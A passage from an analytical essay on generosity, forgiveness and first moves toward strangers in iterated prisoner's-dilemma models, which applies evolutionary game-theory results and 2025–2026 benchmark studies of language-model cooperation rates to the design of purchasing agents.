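If no strategy lasts forever, a designer should ask which ones a population returns to most often. The strongest evidence for generosity comes from Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They study generous zero-determinant strategies. If the generous agent earns 1 point less than it would from mutual cooperation, its counterpart earns χ points less, where χ is between 0 and 1. (This χ is the inverse of the extortion factor in Press and Dyson's work.)

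Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy robust if no newcomer has a better than 1 in N chance of replacing it. They prove that, when selection is weak, a generous zero-determinant strategy is robust if

χ ≥ (N + 1)/(2N − 1).

In a large population, the counterpart's loss must therefore be at least about half the generous agent's. With only two agents, no generous strategy passes.

In the donation game, where cooperating costs c and gives the other side b, GTFT belongs to this family. A forgiveness rate of q corresponds to

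q = (1 − χ)(b − c)/(b + χc).

Stewart and Plotkin list GTFT as not robust, but they mean GTFT at its highest safe rate, where χ is 0 and the counterpart loses nothing by defecting. At lower rates, GTFT is robust by their test. With b = 3 and c = 1, as in their simulations, the condition gives these limits.

| Population size | 3 | 5 | 10 | 100 | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest robust forgiveness rate under weak selection | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

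The highest rate that deters a single self-interested counterpart in this game is 0.67, more than twice as high. The difference comes from cliques, meaning newcomers that cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else. While they are rare, they earn 3q a round from GTFT agents, which is less than the 2 that GTFT agents earn together if q is below 2/3. But when selection is weak, they can become much more common by chance. In a large population, the condition then depends on which group earns more when newcomers make up a third of the agents. At that point newcomers also benefit from cooperating with each other, and they earn more if q is above 2/7, or about 0.29.

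Stronger selection eliminates such a clique while it is still small. Under the condition Stewart and Plotkin later derived for strong selection, GTFT's limit in this game returns to 2/3. A designer who doesn't know how quickly users react to differences in earnings should use the lower figure. Cliques are a realistic worry because the Southampton team showed in the 2004 tournament that programs can recognise each other from their opening moves.

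Stewart and Plotkin also simulated populations in which any strategy with a one-round memory could appear. Unless they were very small, these populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies as chance would predict. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) also did well, but Stewart and Plotkin found a strategy that could replace it. They attribute the success of generous strategies partly to moderation. These strategies lose to defectors by only a small margin and do well with each other.

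### Partners and rivals

Hilbe and colleagues place most successful strategies in one of two groups, partners and rivals. A partner never defects first, and responds so that its counterpart can't earn more than it would by cooperating. A rival never earns less than its counterpart. GTFT below its limit is a partner, always defecting is a rival, and always cooperating is neither.

Simulated populations in the paper spend far more time near two groups of strategies, partners and rivals, than chance would predict. Nowak made a stronger claim to the Harvard Gazette (2018), that "evolution always leads to one or the other". Large populations, long relationships, rare mistakes and a high benefit from cooperation favour partners. Small populations and short relationships favour rivals.

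Population size matters because copying depends on relative scores. If a company tests two purchasing agents against each other and keeps the one that earned more, an agent can win by lowering the other's score, even if its own score falls. Among a thousand agents, lowering one counterpart's score hardly changes an agent's rank, while earning 3 points with many counterparts improves it a lot.

Rivals can also help cooperation get started. Extortioners never do worse than a defector they play against, so they can spread among defectors, and they reward counterparts that begin to cooperate. Hilbe and colleagues found in 2012 that extortion can speed up the arrival of cooperation, though it isn't where evolution ends up. In *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013) found that in large populations extortioners appear only temporarily, as the population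 moves from selfish strategies to accommodating ones, which never earn more than their counterparts. The accommodating strategies can later give way too, and the cycle starts again.

A few strategies belong to both groups. *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* identifies CAPRI, the strategy that remembers three rounds, as one of them and reports that it did well in evolutionary simulations under a wide range of conditions. GTFT has the advantage of simplicity, but it isn't a rival, because it earns less than any counterpart whose defections it forgives. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* reports that strategies like GTFT evolve when players take turns, while strategies like WSLS evolve when they move simultaneously. It also finds that cooperation is unlikely to evolve in either kind of game if relationships last fewer than about ten rounds.

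### When the stakes change too

All these models keep the payoffs fixed while strategies change. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, let both change. They start with the donation game at b = 3 and c = 1, and assume that agents can raise the benefit of cooperation only by raising its cost. In their main example, b = 1.25c + 1.75. The table shows how the game changes along that line. The last row gives GTFT's limit, calculated with the earlier formula, 1 − c/b.

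| Cost of cooperating (c) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the other side (b) | 3 | 4.25 | 8 | 14.25 |
| Each side's gain from mutual cooperation | 2 | 2.25 | 3 | 4.25 |
| Highest forgiveness rate that deters defection | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

While most agents cooperate, those with higher stakes earn more, so higher stakes spread. But what an agent gives up to cooperate grows faster in proportion than the benefit it produces, so defection becomes more tempting and defectors eventually take over. Average earnings can then fall, even though mutual cooperation would now yield more than ever. Stewart and Plotkin found the same collapse when selection was weak and when payoffs changed more slowly than strategies.

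This is a serious objection to a fixed forgiveness rate. An agent with a rate of 0.5 is safe at the start of this example, but a defector can exploit it once the cost passes about 2.3. Purchasing agents could become exploitable in the same way if successful deals led their companies to share increasingly large and expensive stocks.

The outcome depends on how benefits and costs are linked. Cooperation survived when the benefit could rise without the cost, as it might if two companies found a cheaper way to share a delivery. It also became more common when costs rose faster than benefits, because agents then evolved toward lower stakes. When an exploited cooperator could recover part of the benefit it had lost, cooperating with a defector became better than defecting in return, and most agents ended up taking turns.

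*Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (Su, McAvoy and colleagues, 2019) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, agents' past actions determine which game they play next, which can greatly reduce the benefit-to-cost ratio needed for cooperation to evolve. So growing stakes don't have to be harmful. A designer could make larger deals conditional on past cooperation and lower the forgiveness rate as the temptation to defect grows.

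### How much variety helps

Most of these simulations assume that mutations are so rare that one newcomer either takes over or dies out before the next arrives. This simplifies the mathematics, but Tkadlec and colleagues find that it understates how well cooperation can do. With very rare mutations, they saw little cooperation when its cost was more than half its benefit. In a population of 100 with strategies that respond only to the counterpart's last move, mutation rates of 1% to 3% worked best and could sustain high cooperation even when the benefit was only slightly above the cost.

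To find out why, the researchers ran a smaller model with three strategies: always defect, always cooperate, and generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) with a forgiveness rate of 0.1. The cost of cooperating was 70% of the benefit. At mutation rates between about 2.5% and 6%, most agents used GTFT and about 90% of moves were cooperative. At rates below about 0.4%, almost every agent defected almost all the time. If agents chose their strategies at random, each strategy would have a third of the population and about 57% of moves would be cooperative.

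A moderate mutation rate helps in two ways. It keeps adding GTFT agents to a population of defectors until there are enough of them to prosper. It also keeps a few defectors in a generous population, where they exploit agents that always cooperate more than they exploit GTFT agents, so the population doesn't lose its ability to retaliate. When Tkadlec and colleagues removed the always-cooperate strategy from the small model, cooperation stayed high even when mutations were rare, which is strong evidence that the drift toward unconditional cooperation causes the collapse.

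In the larger model, cooperation fell again at high mutation rates, before random choice overwhelmed selection. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, also found that changing the mutation rate, how much players remembered, or how quickly new players replaced old ones could switch a population between cooperation and defection.

If nearly every company used copies of one cooperative model, its agents would rarely meet a defector. An update that stopped the agents from retaliating would cost their companies nothing at first and might earn them slightly more, so nobody would have a reason to reverse it until defectors arrived. Developers could guard against this by testing each update against defectors before releasing it.

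## How should an agent treat a counterpart that has no record?

In the evolutionary models, each agent's earnings depend on the mix of strategies in the population. A purchasing agent that deals with a new company meets one counterpart from a mix it can't observe, and it has to choose an opening move. A forgiveness rate can't help it choose, because the counterpart hasn't done anything yet.

### What the first move is worth

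Suppose a share x of strangers play tit-for-tat (TFT) and the rest always defect. The agent can play TFT, which opens with cooperation, or it can always defect. With a TFT counterpart, TFT earns (4w − 2)/(1 − w) points more than always defecting, where w is the continuation probability. With a defector, TFT earns one point less. Opening with cooperation therefore pays if x(4w − 2)/(1 − w) is greater than 1 − x, or

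x > (1 − w)/(3w − 1).

| Continuation probability (w) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain with a TFT counterpart | 0 | 1 | 2.7 | 6 | 16 | 36 |
| Loss to a defector | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of TFT counterparts needed | Never pays | 50% | 27% | 14% | 6% | 3% |

The 6% at w = 0.9 is the share TFT needed in order to spread among defectors. *Humans expect generosity* reports that about half of people cooperate in one-off games or in the first round of repeated ones. If half of all unknown agents cooperated first and then reciprocated, opening with cooperation would be worthwhile whenever w was above 0.6. But someone who cooperates once may not reciprocate later, and nobody knows whether unknown agents resemble people in this respect.

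The table also makes cooperation look better than it should, because it compares cooperation with always defecting, which is a poor alternative. A cleverer agent could over-order in the first month, then keep defecting if the counterpart also over-ordered. If the counterpart cooperated, the agent would cooperate from the second month on and accept one month of retaliation. At w = 0.9, this plan earns 29.3 points with a TFT counterpart, 0.7 less than opening with cooperation, and with a defector it earns one point more than opening with cooperation. Opening with cooperation is therefore better only if more than 59% of strangers play TFT.

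This plan has two weaknesses. If both agents use it, each sees the other defect in the first month, and they never cooperate. Some counterparts may also never forgive a first defection, and the agent would earn about 12 points with one of them instead of 30. If one reciprocator in ten is that strict, the share of reciprocators needed to justify opening with cooperation falls from 59% to 29%.

### Encounters that may never be repeated

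People are often generous to someone they don't expect to meet again. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* gives the example of a traveller who tips in a foreign restaurant without planning to return. Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, argue that this habit can come from ordinary reciprocity, because nobody can be sure that an encounter is a one-off.

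Their argument compares the losses from two mistakes. Suppose an agent gives up 1 point each time it cooperates, and its counterpart gains 3. An agent that cooperates in a one-off encounter loses 1 point. An agent that always defects against a tit-for-tat counterpart, in a relationship that lasts ten rounds on average, earns 3 points instead of 20, a loss of 17. If every counterpart reciprocates, cooperating first earns more on average as long as the chance of a lasting relationship is above one in 18.

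Delton and colleagues tested this argument by simulating populations of 500 agents over 10,000 generations. Each pair played either a one-off game or a repeated one, and each agent saw an imperfect clue about which it was. In one set of simulations, agents judged which type of game was more likely as accurately as the clue allowed. At the start, they almost never cooperated when they believed the game was a one-off, but selection could change that tendency.

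In a typical case, half of the games were one-offs, and an agent that believed it was in one had a 16% chance of being wrong. When repeated games lasted five rounds on average, agents evolved to cooperate 87% of the time despite believing that the game was a one-off. When the average was ten rounds, they did so 96% of the time. With the same ten-round average but better clues, which reduced the chance of error to 7%, they did so 47% of the time.

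The simulated agents could only play TFT or always defect. In a published letter, McNally and Tanner objected that real players can defect at first and cooperate later, or forgive a counterpart that does so. In the example above, an agent that defects once and then makes amends gives up only 1.7 points with a TFT counterpart, instead of 17. Cooperating first then earns more on average only if the chance of a lasting relationship is above 37%. If the counterpart also forgives two thirds of defections, defecting first earns slightly more even in a lasting relationship. An agent therefore has less reason to cooperate first when strangers forgive defections.

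Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to McNally and Tanner*, accepted that hesitant strategies might reduce the advantage of cooperating in apparent one-off encounters, but said that selection would still favour cooperation. Later modelling counts against that reply. Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, report that when Zefferman added repentant and forgiving strategies to the same kind of model, the advantage shrank greatly, and in some cases selection favoured defection.

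*Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) raises a broader objection. In its models, players choose how much to give, and the recipient gets twice that amount. Repeated dealings supported generous first offers only when the models excluded "ambiguous" strategies, which answer small gifts with larger ones and large gifts with smaller ones. When the models allowed these strategies, cooperation often spread but never lasted, even in relationships of 1,000 interactions. Adding competition between groups made cooperation within groups stable, but players remained uncooperative toward outsiders. Participants in an experiment in Papua New Guinea showed the same pattern. Two agents that work for unrelated companies are more like outsiders than members of one group.

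A designer can estimate the chance of another meeting and calculate the expected benefit of generosity directly, without settling how human generosity evolved. The thermostat agent might know, for example, that its company will stop using this sensor in spring. But the benefit of a lasting relationship also depends on recognising the counterpart next time. Delton and colleagues assume this recognition, but software makes it harder.

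### When a stranger may be an old cheat

An agent that defects and then returns under a new name looks like a stranger again. Suppose a company renames its purchasing agent every month, and that agent over-orders each time. If the supplier's agent cooperates with every newcomer, it earns nothing in ten months, while the purchasing agent earns 50. Under a single name, the purchasing agent would have earned 14 and the supplier's agent 9. The supplier's agent never retaliates against the renamed agent because it doesn't recognize it, so its forgiveness rate makes no difference.

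Cheats who change names also make up a larger share of newcomers. Suppose 90 honest companies and 10 cheats enter a market. If each honest company introduces itself once and each cheat takes a new name every month for a year, honest companies account for 90 of the 210 newcomers, or 43%. That is still far above the 6% needed to make cooperation worthwhile at w = 0.9. But if each cheat can create 1,000 agents, honest companies make up less than 1% of newcomers, and cooperating with every unknown name is no longer worthwhile.

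Friedman and Resnick (2001) analysed this problem for the early internet in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In each round of their model, some players leave, others join, and everyone plays a prisoner's dilemma with a random partner. Players can see each name's history, but anyone can take a new name for free. If names were permanent, players could cooperate with newcomers and punish only recent rule-breakers. With free names, a cheat can escape that punishment by returning as a newcomer.

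In theory, players could still sustain full cooperation by agreeing that everyone will defect forever once anyone defects, but then one malicious player or mistyped move would end cooperation for all. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where mistakes sometimes happen, no equilibrium sustains much more cooperation than one in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have a good record.

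In the sensor game, dues could mean that an established agent over-orders during a newcomer's first month while the newcomer orders only what it needs. A cheat that defects and then changes its name gains 2 points that month but loses 3 the next, when it is a newcomer again. One month of dues therefore deters it if its chance of still trading next month is at least 2/3. But an honest newcomer also loses 3 points while the established agent gains only 2, so the pair is one point worse off.

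Friedman and Resnick describe an example of this harm among people. An online support group for about 400 parents of premature babies discovered that one member had invented her story. Some parents stopped posting, and members agreed to let a coordinator verify who they were. The suspicion put off some newcomers.

The strongest argument against generosity toward agents with no record is that a cheater can easily replace an agent that has a bad record with a new one. A developer can start a thousand agents from one configuration file, which takes less effort than opening a thousand email accounts. But honest companies also replace their agents often, and if records belong to individual agents, every replacement has to earn trust again. Attaching the record to the company avoids that problem and stops a cheating company from escaping its past with a new agent, provided it can't easily register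 as a new company.

### Ways to limit the risk

Besides charging dues, agents can deal with newcomers by starting with small stakes, and an agent that is more pessimistic about strangers can make the first deal smaller. Suppose two agents try the one-tenth trade described earlier for a single month, and move to the full trade if the trial goes well. At w = 0.9, cooperating in the trial is worthwhile if more than about 0.6% of strangers play TFT, compared with 6% when they start with the full trade. At w = 0.6, the figure falls from 50% to about 3%.

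Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* reaches a similar result in a more general model. Two partners, each unsure of the other's motives, jointly choose how the stakes change over time. In the best equilibria, the stakes generally start small and grow. Good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are at the start, and their behaviour soon distinguishes them from bad ones. An online experiment in *Gradualism in a principal agent interaction* supports part of this. People who relied on a partner earned more when the stakes started small and rose than when they stayed the same.

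Even a one-month trial delays the gains from cooperation, so it beats a full-sized cooperative opening only if more than two thirds of strangers are defectors. A patient cheat can also pass the trial and defect when the full trade begins, so going from a tenth of the full trade to all of it in one step offers little protection against such a cheat. Smaller steps limit what the cheat can take at each stage but delay the gains further.

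An agent also has more reason to open with cooperation if it can leave. Raihani and Bshary point out that a cooperative first move can test whether a partner is worth keeping. If one stranger in ten reciprocates, an agent that leaves after each defection will meet nine defectors on average before it finds a reciprocator. Compared with mutual defection, it loses one point to each defector and then gains two points a month with the reciprocator, so it recovers its losses in about five months.

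An agent can also divide a single deal into steps. Raihani and Bshary describe models in which this makes cooperation possible even between players who will never meet again, because each can stop if the other doesn't do its part. An agent buying 500 sensors might pay for 50, wait for delivery, and then pay for the next 50. A stranger that disappears can take at most a tenth of the money.

Deposits work even when neither side expects to meet again. If each agent in the sensor game deposits slightly more than 2 points and forfeits them to the other if it over-orders, cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the counterpart does. Somebody has to hold the deposits and verify the orders, which the distributor could do. An honest agent would also lose its deposit if a software fault doubled its order.

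Friedman and Resnick consider a fee for each new name. At w = 0.9, a fee of about 2.2 points would deter a cheat from taking a new name after each defection. A company that stays for ten months and earns 30 points can easily afford it. A company that needs sensors only once would earn 3 points and keep 0.8, less than the 1 point it would get from mutual defection. The fee would therefore keep out some honest companies, whereas a refundable deposit would cost them nothing if they cooperated.

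Agents can also prove who they act for. Ford and Strauss (2008) argue that disposable identities undermine accountability more than anonymity does. They propose giving each real person a single online persona, with in-person gatherings to enforce the limit. Friedman and Resnick suggest certificates that allow each person one name in a given community without revealing who they are. Markets for AI agents could apply the same limit to companies. The distributor could enforce it using the bank details and delivery address it already has for each buyer. Two agents that meet online to exchange sales forecasts would need another authority to issue the certificates.

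### What made language models cooperate

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these arrangements using language models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models were told to maximise their own points and played the prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which individual and shared interests conflict. All of these models are older than today's leading ones.

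Two of the arrangements need no history. Under mediation, a player can hand its decision to a mediator whose rule everyone knows. In the sensor game, the distributor could be the mediator, placing normal orders for both companies if both delegated and over-ordering for the one that delegated if the other didn't. No agent would do worse by delegating than by deciding for itself. Under contracts, players agree on payments that depend on their moves, like the deposits above. The models proposed the mediator rules and contracts, then voted on them.

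The other arrangements let players see past behaviour. Under repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 and saw up to three past rounds. Under reputation, models changed partners every round and saw their new partner's recent moves. One version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.

In the table, 0% is what players earn if everyone defects, and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated users switching to models that earned more.

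| Arrangement | All models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including earlier partners' behaviour | 23% | Not tested |
| Reputation, partner's own moves only | 32% | Not tested |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all support full cooperation among rational players, so the theory doesn't explain these gaps. Reputation worked badly because the models used it poorly. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. When a partner had just defected, they defected 80% to 100% of the time.

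This behaviour undermines the system of dues, because newcomers accept poor treatment only if a good record later earns them better treatment. Among these models, a counterpart could do better with no record than with a good one, so it would have a reason to change its name. A developer who wants reputation to work may therefore have to program how the agent uses records instead of leaving that to the model.

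The results support contracts and mediation more strongly, and these also suit strangers because they can work in a single round. But both require an enforcer that the two sides trust. Less capable models also had trouble using these mechanisms. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator their group had chosen.

### Whether models notice that a partner is new

People cooperate much less when their partners keep changing. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compares models with people who had played 100 rounds in an earlier experiment. The people cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner but only 28.5% when partners were shuffled. Gao and Raffo gave five small open models the same payoffs and told them either that they had the same partner throughout or that their partner would change.

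When told that their partner would change, most of the models barely changed how often they cooperated, or changed in the opposite direction from people. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round under both conditions. Gemma's cooperation rate fell from 93% to 88%, the largest decrease among the models. Phi's rose from 28% to 50%, and Llama's also rose.

This is limited evidence about the agents companies use today. The models have only a few billion parameters, and each result comes from a single run of 100 rounds. In the shuffled condition, the models played an opponent without memory rather than a changing group of strangers. Cooperating was also often profitable. Qwen earned 300 points with shuffled partners, while people averaged 157. The study therefore shows that these models responded little to being told that partners would change, but it can't show how much that would hurt their scores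 among real strangers.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham et al., 2026) reports similar rigidity in newer commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.20. Six players could pay into a shared fund to avoid a possible disaster. In some games, the model's five partners followed fixed rules that made any contribution by the model a loss, because the fund would either fill without its help or never fill. None of the five models tested made the best response, which was to contribute nothing. Two kept paying even after the outcome was certain. The models could see their partners' past moves, so even a record may not be enough to change how a model behaves.

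In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, Tonini and Galke (2025) measured first moves toward strangers more directly. Six copies of one model played in a tournament, and in the first round of each match the prompt described the opponent only as unknown. In one version, each agent tried to maximise its own score. In another, agents played for themselves and for one of two rival teams. In a third, there was only team rivalry, with no matches between teammates.

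| Share of first moves that were cooperative | Qwen3 14B | Phi-4 | Cogito 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score only | 27% | 29% | 61% |
| Own score and team rivalry | 39% | 43% | 65% |
| Team rivalry only | 26% | 29% | 71% |

With no teams, all three models were slightly more generous to strangers than to opponents they had already played. They cooperated more often in first rounds than over the whole tournament, where their rates were 22%, 21% and 50%. But a match could continue after the first round, so a model could have cooperated for the sake of a longer relationship. Cogito, the most generous of the three, also did worst on questions about the game, so its generosity may not have been strategic.

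Combining individual and team goals raised first-move cooperation by 12 to 14 percentage points in Qwen3 and Phi-4, although the agents didn't know which team the stranger belonged to. A company could therefore change how its agent treats strangers by describing the agent's goals differently, even if the instructions never mention strangers.

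## How do today's AI models treat their counterparts?

A purchasing agent built on a commercial language model takes on that model's habits toward counterparts. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) measured those habits in 25 models from seven developers. The models made 826,990 decisions across 38 games.

Ten of the games are about cooperation. Four are versions of the prisoner's dilemma, one of them with the sensor game's payoffs, and most of the others involve a shared fund, bill or resource. Most matches lasted ten rounds. The prompt gave the rules, the number of rounds and both players' previous moves. It labelled the two moves with neutral letters such as J and F, so a model couldn't choose a move just because it was called "cooperate".

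Sixteen of the models, mostly small, cheap ones, played each other, copies of themselves, and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat (TFT) and always defect. They played five matches for each combination of game and opponent. The nine larger models played only the fixed strategies, with one match per combination. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated across the ten cooperation games.

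| Model | Overall | After the counterpart cooperated | After the counterpart defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 36.6% | 50.7% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
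| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 are the two extremes among the 25 models. People cooperate in about 37% of one-off prisoner's dilemmas, according to a review that Affonso cites. The models were much more alike in coordination and competition games, such as auctions, so skill in those games is a poor predictor of how a model will treat a counterpart. Models that cooperate in a dilemma also don't necessarily bargain softly. When two models had to divide a sum, they demanded between 32% and 51% of it on average, regardless of how cooperative they were in other games.

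Agents can have a low cooperation rate without being selfish. In two of the four prisoner's dilemmas, T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, is 6 or 7 instead of the usual value, and the other payoffs are unchanged. Two agents that take turns exploiting each other in these games average 3 or 3.5 points a round, at least as much as they would get by always cooperating.

### First and last moves

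The first round gives the cleanest measure of a default disposition, because the opponent hasn't done anything yet. The models knew how long each match would be, so the last round shows how they acted when they knew the opponent could no longer retaliate.

| Share of moves that were cooperative | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
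| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Fourteen of the 25 models roughly reciprocated, cooperating more than 60% of the time after their counterpart cooperated and less than 20% of the time after it defected. If an agent's counterparts resembled this sample, 56% of them would reciprocate. With a 90% chance of another round after each one, that share is far above the 6% needed for a cooperative opening to beat constant defection, but just below the 59% needed for it to beat over-ordering once and then making amends. A real market may use these models in very different proportions, though.

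Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation in itself, while the Gemini 3 models cooperate only as long as it benefits them. But Affonso concedes that the Claude models may simply not have worked out that defecting scores higher in the last round. Whatever the cause, cooperating in a known last round of the sensor game loses the principal 1 or 2 points that it cannot recover later. A company whose counterpart runs on Gemini 3 Pro has a reason not to announce when the contract will end.

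Whether Gemini defects in the last round also depends on its counterpart. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Gemini 3 always cooperated in the last round if its counterpart had a good reputation. If the counterpart had a bad reputation, Gemini 3 cooperated more when the counterpart displayed cooperative emotions.

### Is 4.5% the real forgiveness rate?

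Claude Opus 4.6 plays almost like tit for tat. Its forgiveness rate of 4.5% is far below the sensor game's limit of one third, so it seems it could forgive much more often. But this rate probably understates how readily it would forgive an isolated mistake.

The figure combines results against every opponent. Most of the thirteen fixed strategies in the prisoner's dilemma never defect against a player that keeps cooperating. The larger Claude models therefore faced defections mostly from the others, which include always defect, a player that moves at random, and strategies that do the opposite of what the model did last. Defecting is the best reply to all of these. Forgiveness improves a model's score only against suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with a defection.

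Suppose a model forgives a third of first defections and no later ones. In a ten-round match against an opponent that always defects, it has nine chances to forgive and takes only the first, a third of the time, so its measured forgiveness rate would average 3.7%. That is slightly lower than Claude Opus 4.6's rate, even though the model forgives isolated accidents as often as generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) does at the limit.

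Among the larger models, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 8 of 179 defections, Gemini 3 Pro after 5 of 181, and GPT-4.1 after 3 of 195. Affonso calls Gemini 3 Pro a "grudge-holder" and the other two "strict reciprocators", but these counts are too small to support that distinction. The evidence is firmer for the smaller models. Gemini 3 Flash forgave 0.3% of 1,875 defections, and Claude Haiku 4.5 forgave 5.1% of 2,370. A model holds a grudge if it keeps defecting after its counterpart has gone back to cooperating. A forgiveness rate near zero doesn't prove this, since plain tit-for-tat has a rate of zero.

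A designer could measure forgiveness more directly with a counterpart that cooperates for several rounds, defects once and then cooperates again. Thirty such matches would be enough to distinguish a model that forgives 5% of defections from one that forgives a third. If the designer calls a model generous when it forgives at least five of the thirty defections, the chance of misjudging either model is less than 2%.

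Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its counterpart defected than after its counterpart cooperated. An agent that learned this would have an incentive to defect.

### What an update can change

Affonso's most useful result for a company that already has an agent concerns successive versions of the same product.

| Product line | Cooperation rate, from older to newer versions |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o 50.3%, GPT-4.1 38.5%, GPT-5 6.3% |
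| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 15.1%, GPT-5 1.5% |
| OpenAI, larger models | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5 69.0%, Claude 4.6 70.9% |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5 70.4%, Claude 4.6 71.5% |

OpenAI's small models became less cooperative with each generation, while Google's Flash models became more cooperative. The larger models don't follow either trend. GPT-5.4 regained most of the cooperation that GPT-5.3 had lost, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was 20 points less cooperative than its predecessor. The estimates are rough because each model played only 56 to 90 matches, but these two changes are larger than their margins of error.

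One of Affonso's warnings is exaggerated. The paper describes a company that upgrades from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini and gets a model that defects "33 times more frequently". In the paper's own figures, defection rose from about 50% of moves to 94%, which is slightly less than double. It was cooperation that fell by a factor of 33, and that was between GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model. Still, a purchasing agent that cooperated almost 90% less often than before would damage most supplier relationships.

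Small and large models are harder to compare because they faced different opponents. Affonso takes the 30-point gap in cooperation between Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude models as a sign that Anthropic's training makes more capable models more cooperative. But Haiku's opponents defected about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.6's defected 28% of the time. If Haiku had met as much cooperation as Opus did, and had responded to cooperation and defection at its usual rates, it would have cooperated 51% of the time after the first round instead of 37%, closing nearly half the gap. This estimate is rough, because a model that defects more also provokes more defection.

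The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are older than today's leading ones. Results have shifted by 20 points or more from one version to the next, so these figures are a poor guide to how later versions will behave. Affonso has published the games and the code, so a company can test a new version before its agent switches to it.

### Where other studies rank the developers differently

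Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven evolutionary tournaments with the sensor game's payoffs. Most had 24 players, with two copies each of ten classical strategies and two models. After each of five phases, high scorers gained copies at the expense of low scorers. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its score and told it the chance that the match would end after each round.

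When the chance of a match ending after each round rose from 10% to 25% and then to 75%, Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation rate fell from 85% to 77% to 2%, while GPT-4o Mini's went from 88% to 87% to 96%. At 75%, further rounds are too unlikely to sustain cooperation. GPT-4o Mini had died out by the third phase, while Gemini grew from 2 copies to 16. But when matches were long, GPT-4o Mini finished with 3 copies and Gemini with 2.

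A final tournament added Claude 3 Haiku. After a counterpart exploited it, Claude returned to cooperation 62.6% of the time, compared with 47.3% for GPT-4o Mini and 9.1% for Gemini. When a match has a 10% chance of ending after each round, a player can forgive at most 26% of the time without becoming exploitable, so a counterpart that knew these rates could have exploited both Claude and GPT-4o Mini. Few players in this mostly cooperative field tried to. Claude finished with five copies, behind Gemini's six but ahead of GPT-4o Mini's three.

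GPT-4o Mini's forgiveness was only 15.5% among the classical strategies, a third of its rate among other models, so a single value of q can't describe its disposition. The mix of opponents may also explain part of the contrast between the forgiving Claude 3 Haiku and the strict Claude Opus 4.6, though these are also very different models. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and all of their models are small and old.

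*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models in a group game. Each of five players receives 20 tokens a round and can put some into a common pool. The pool grows by 60% and the players share it equally, so a player gets back only 0.32 tokens for each one it contributes. In the simplest version, five copies of one model play without communicating. Claude Sonnet 4.5 contributed something in every round, Grok 3 in 16% of rounds, and Qwen Plus never.

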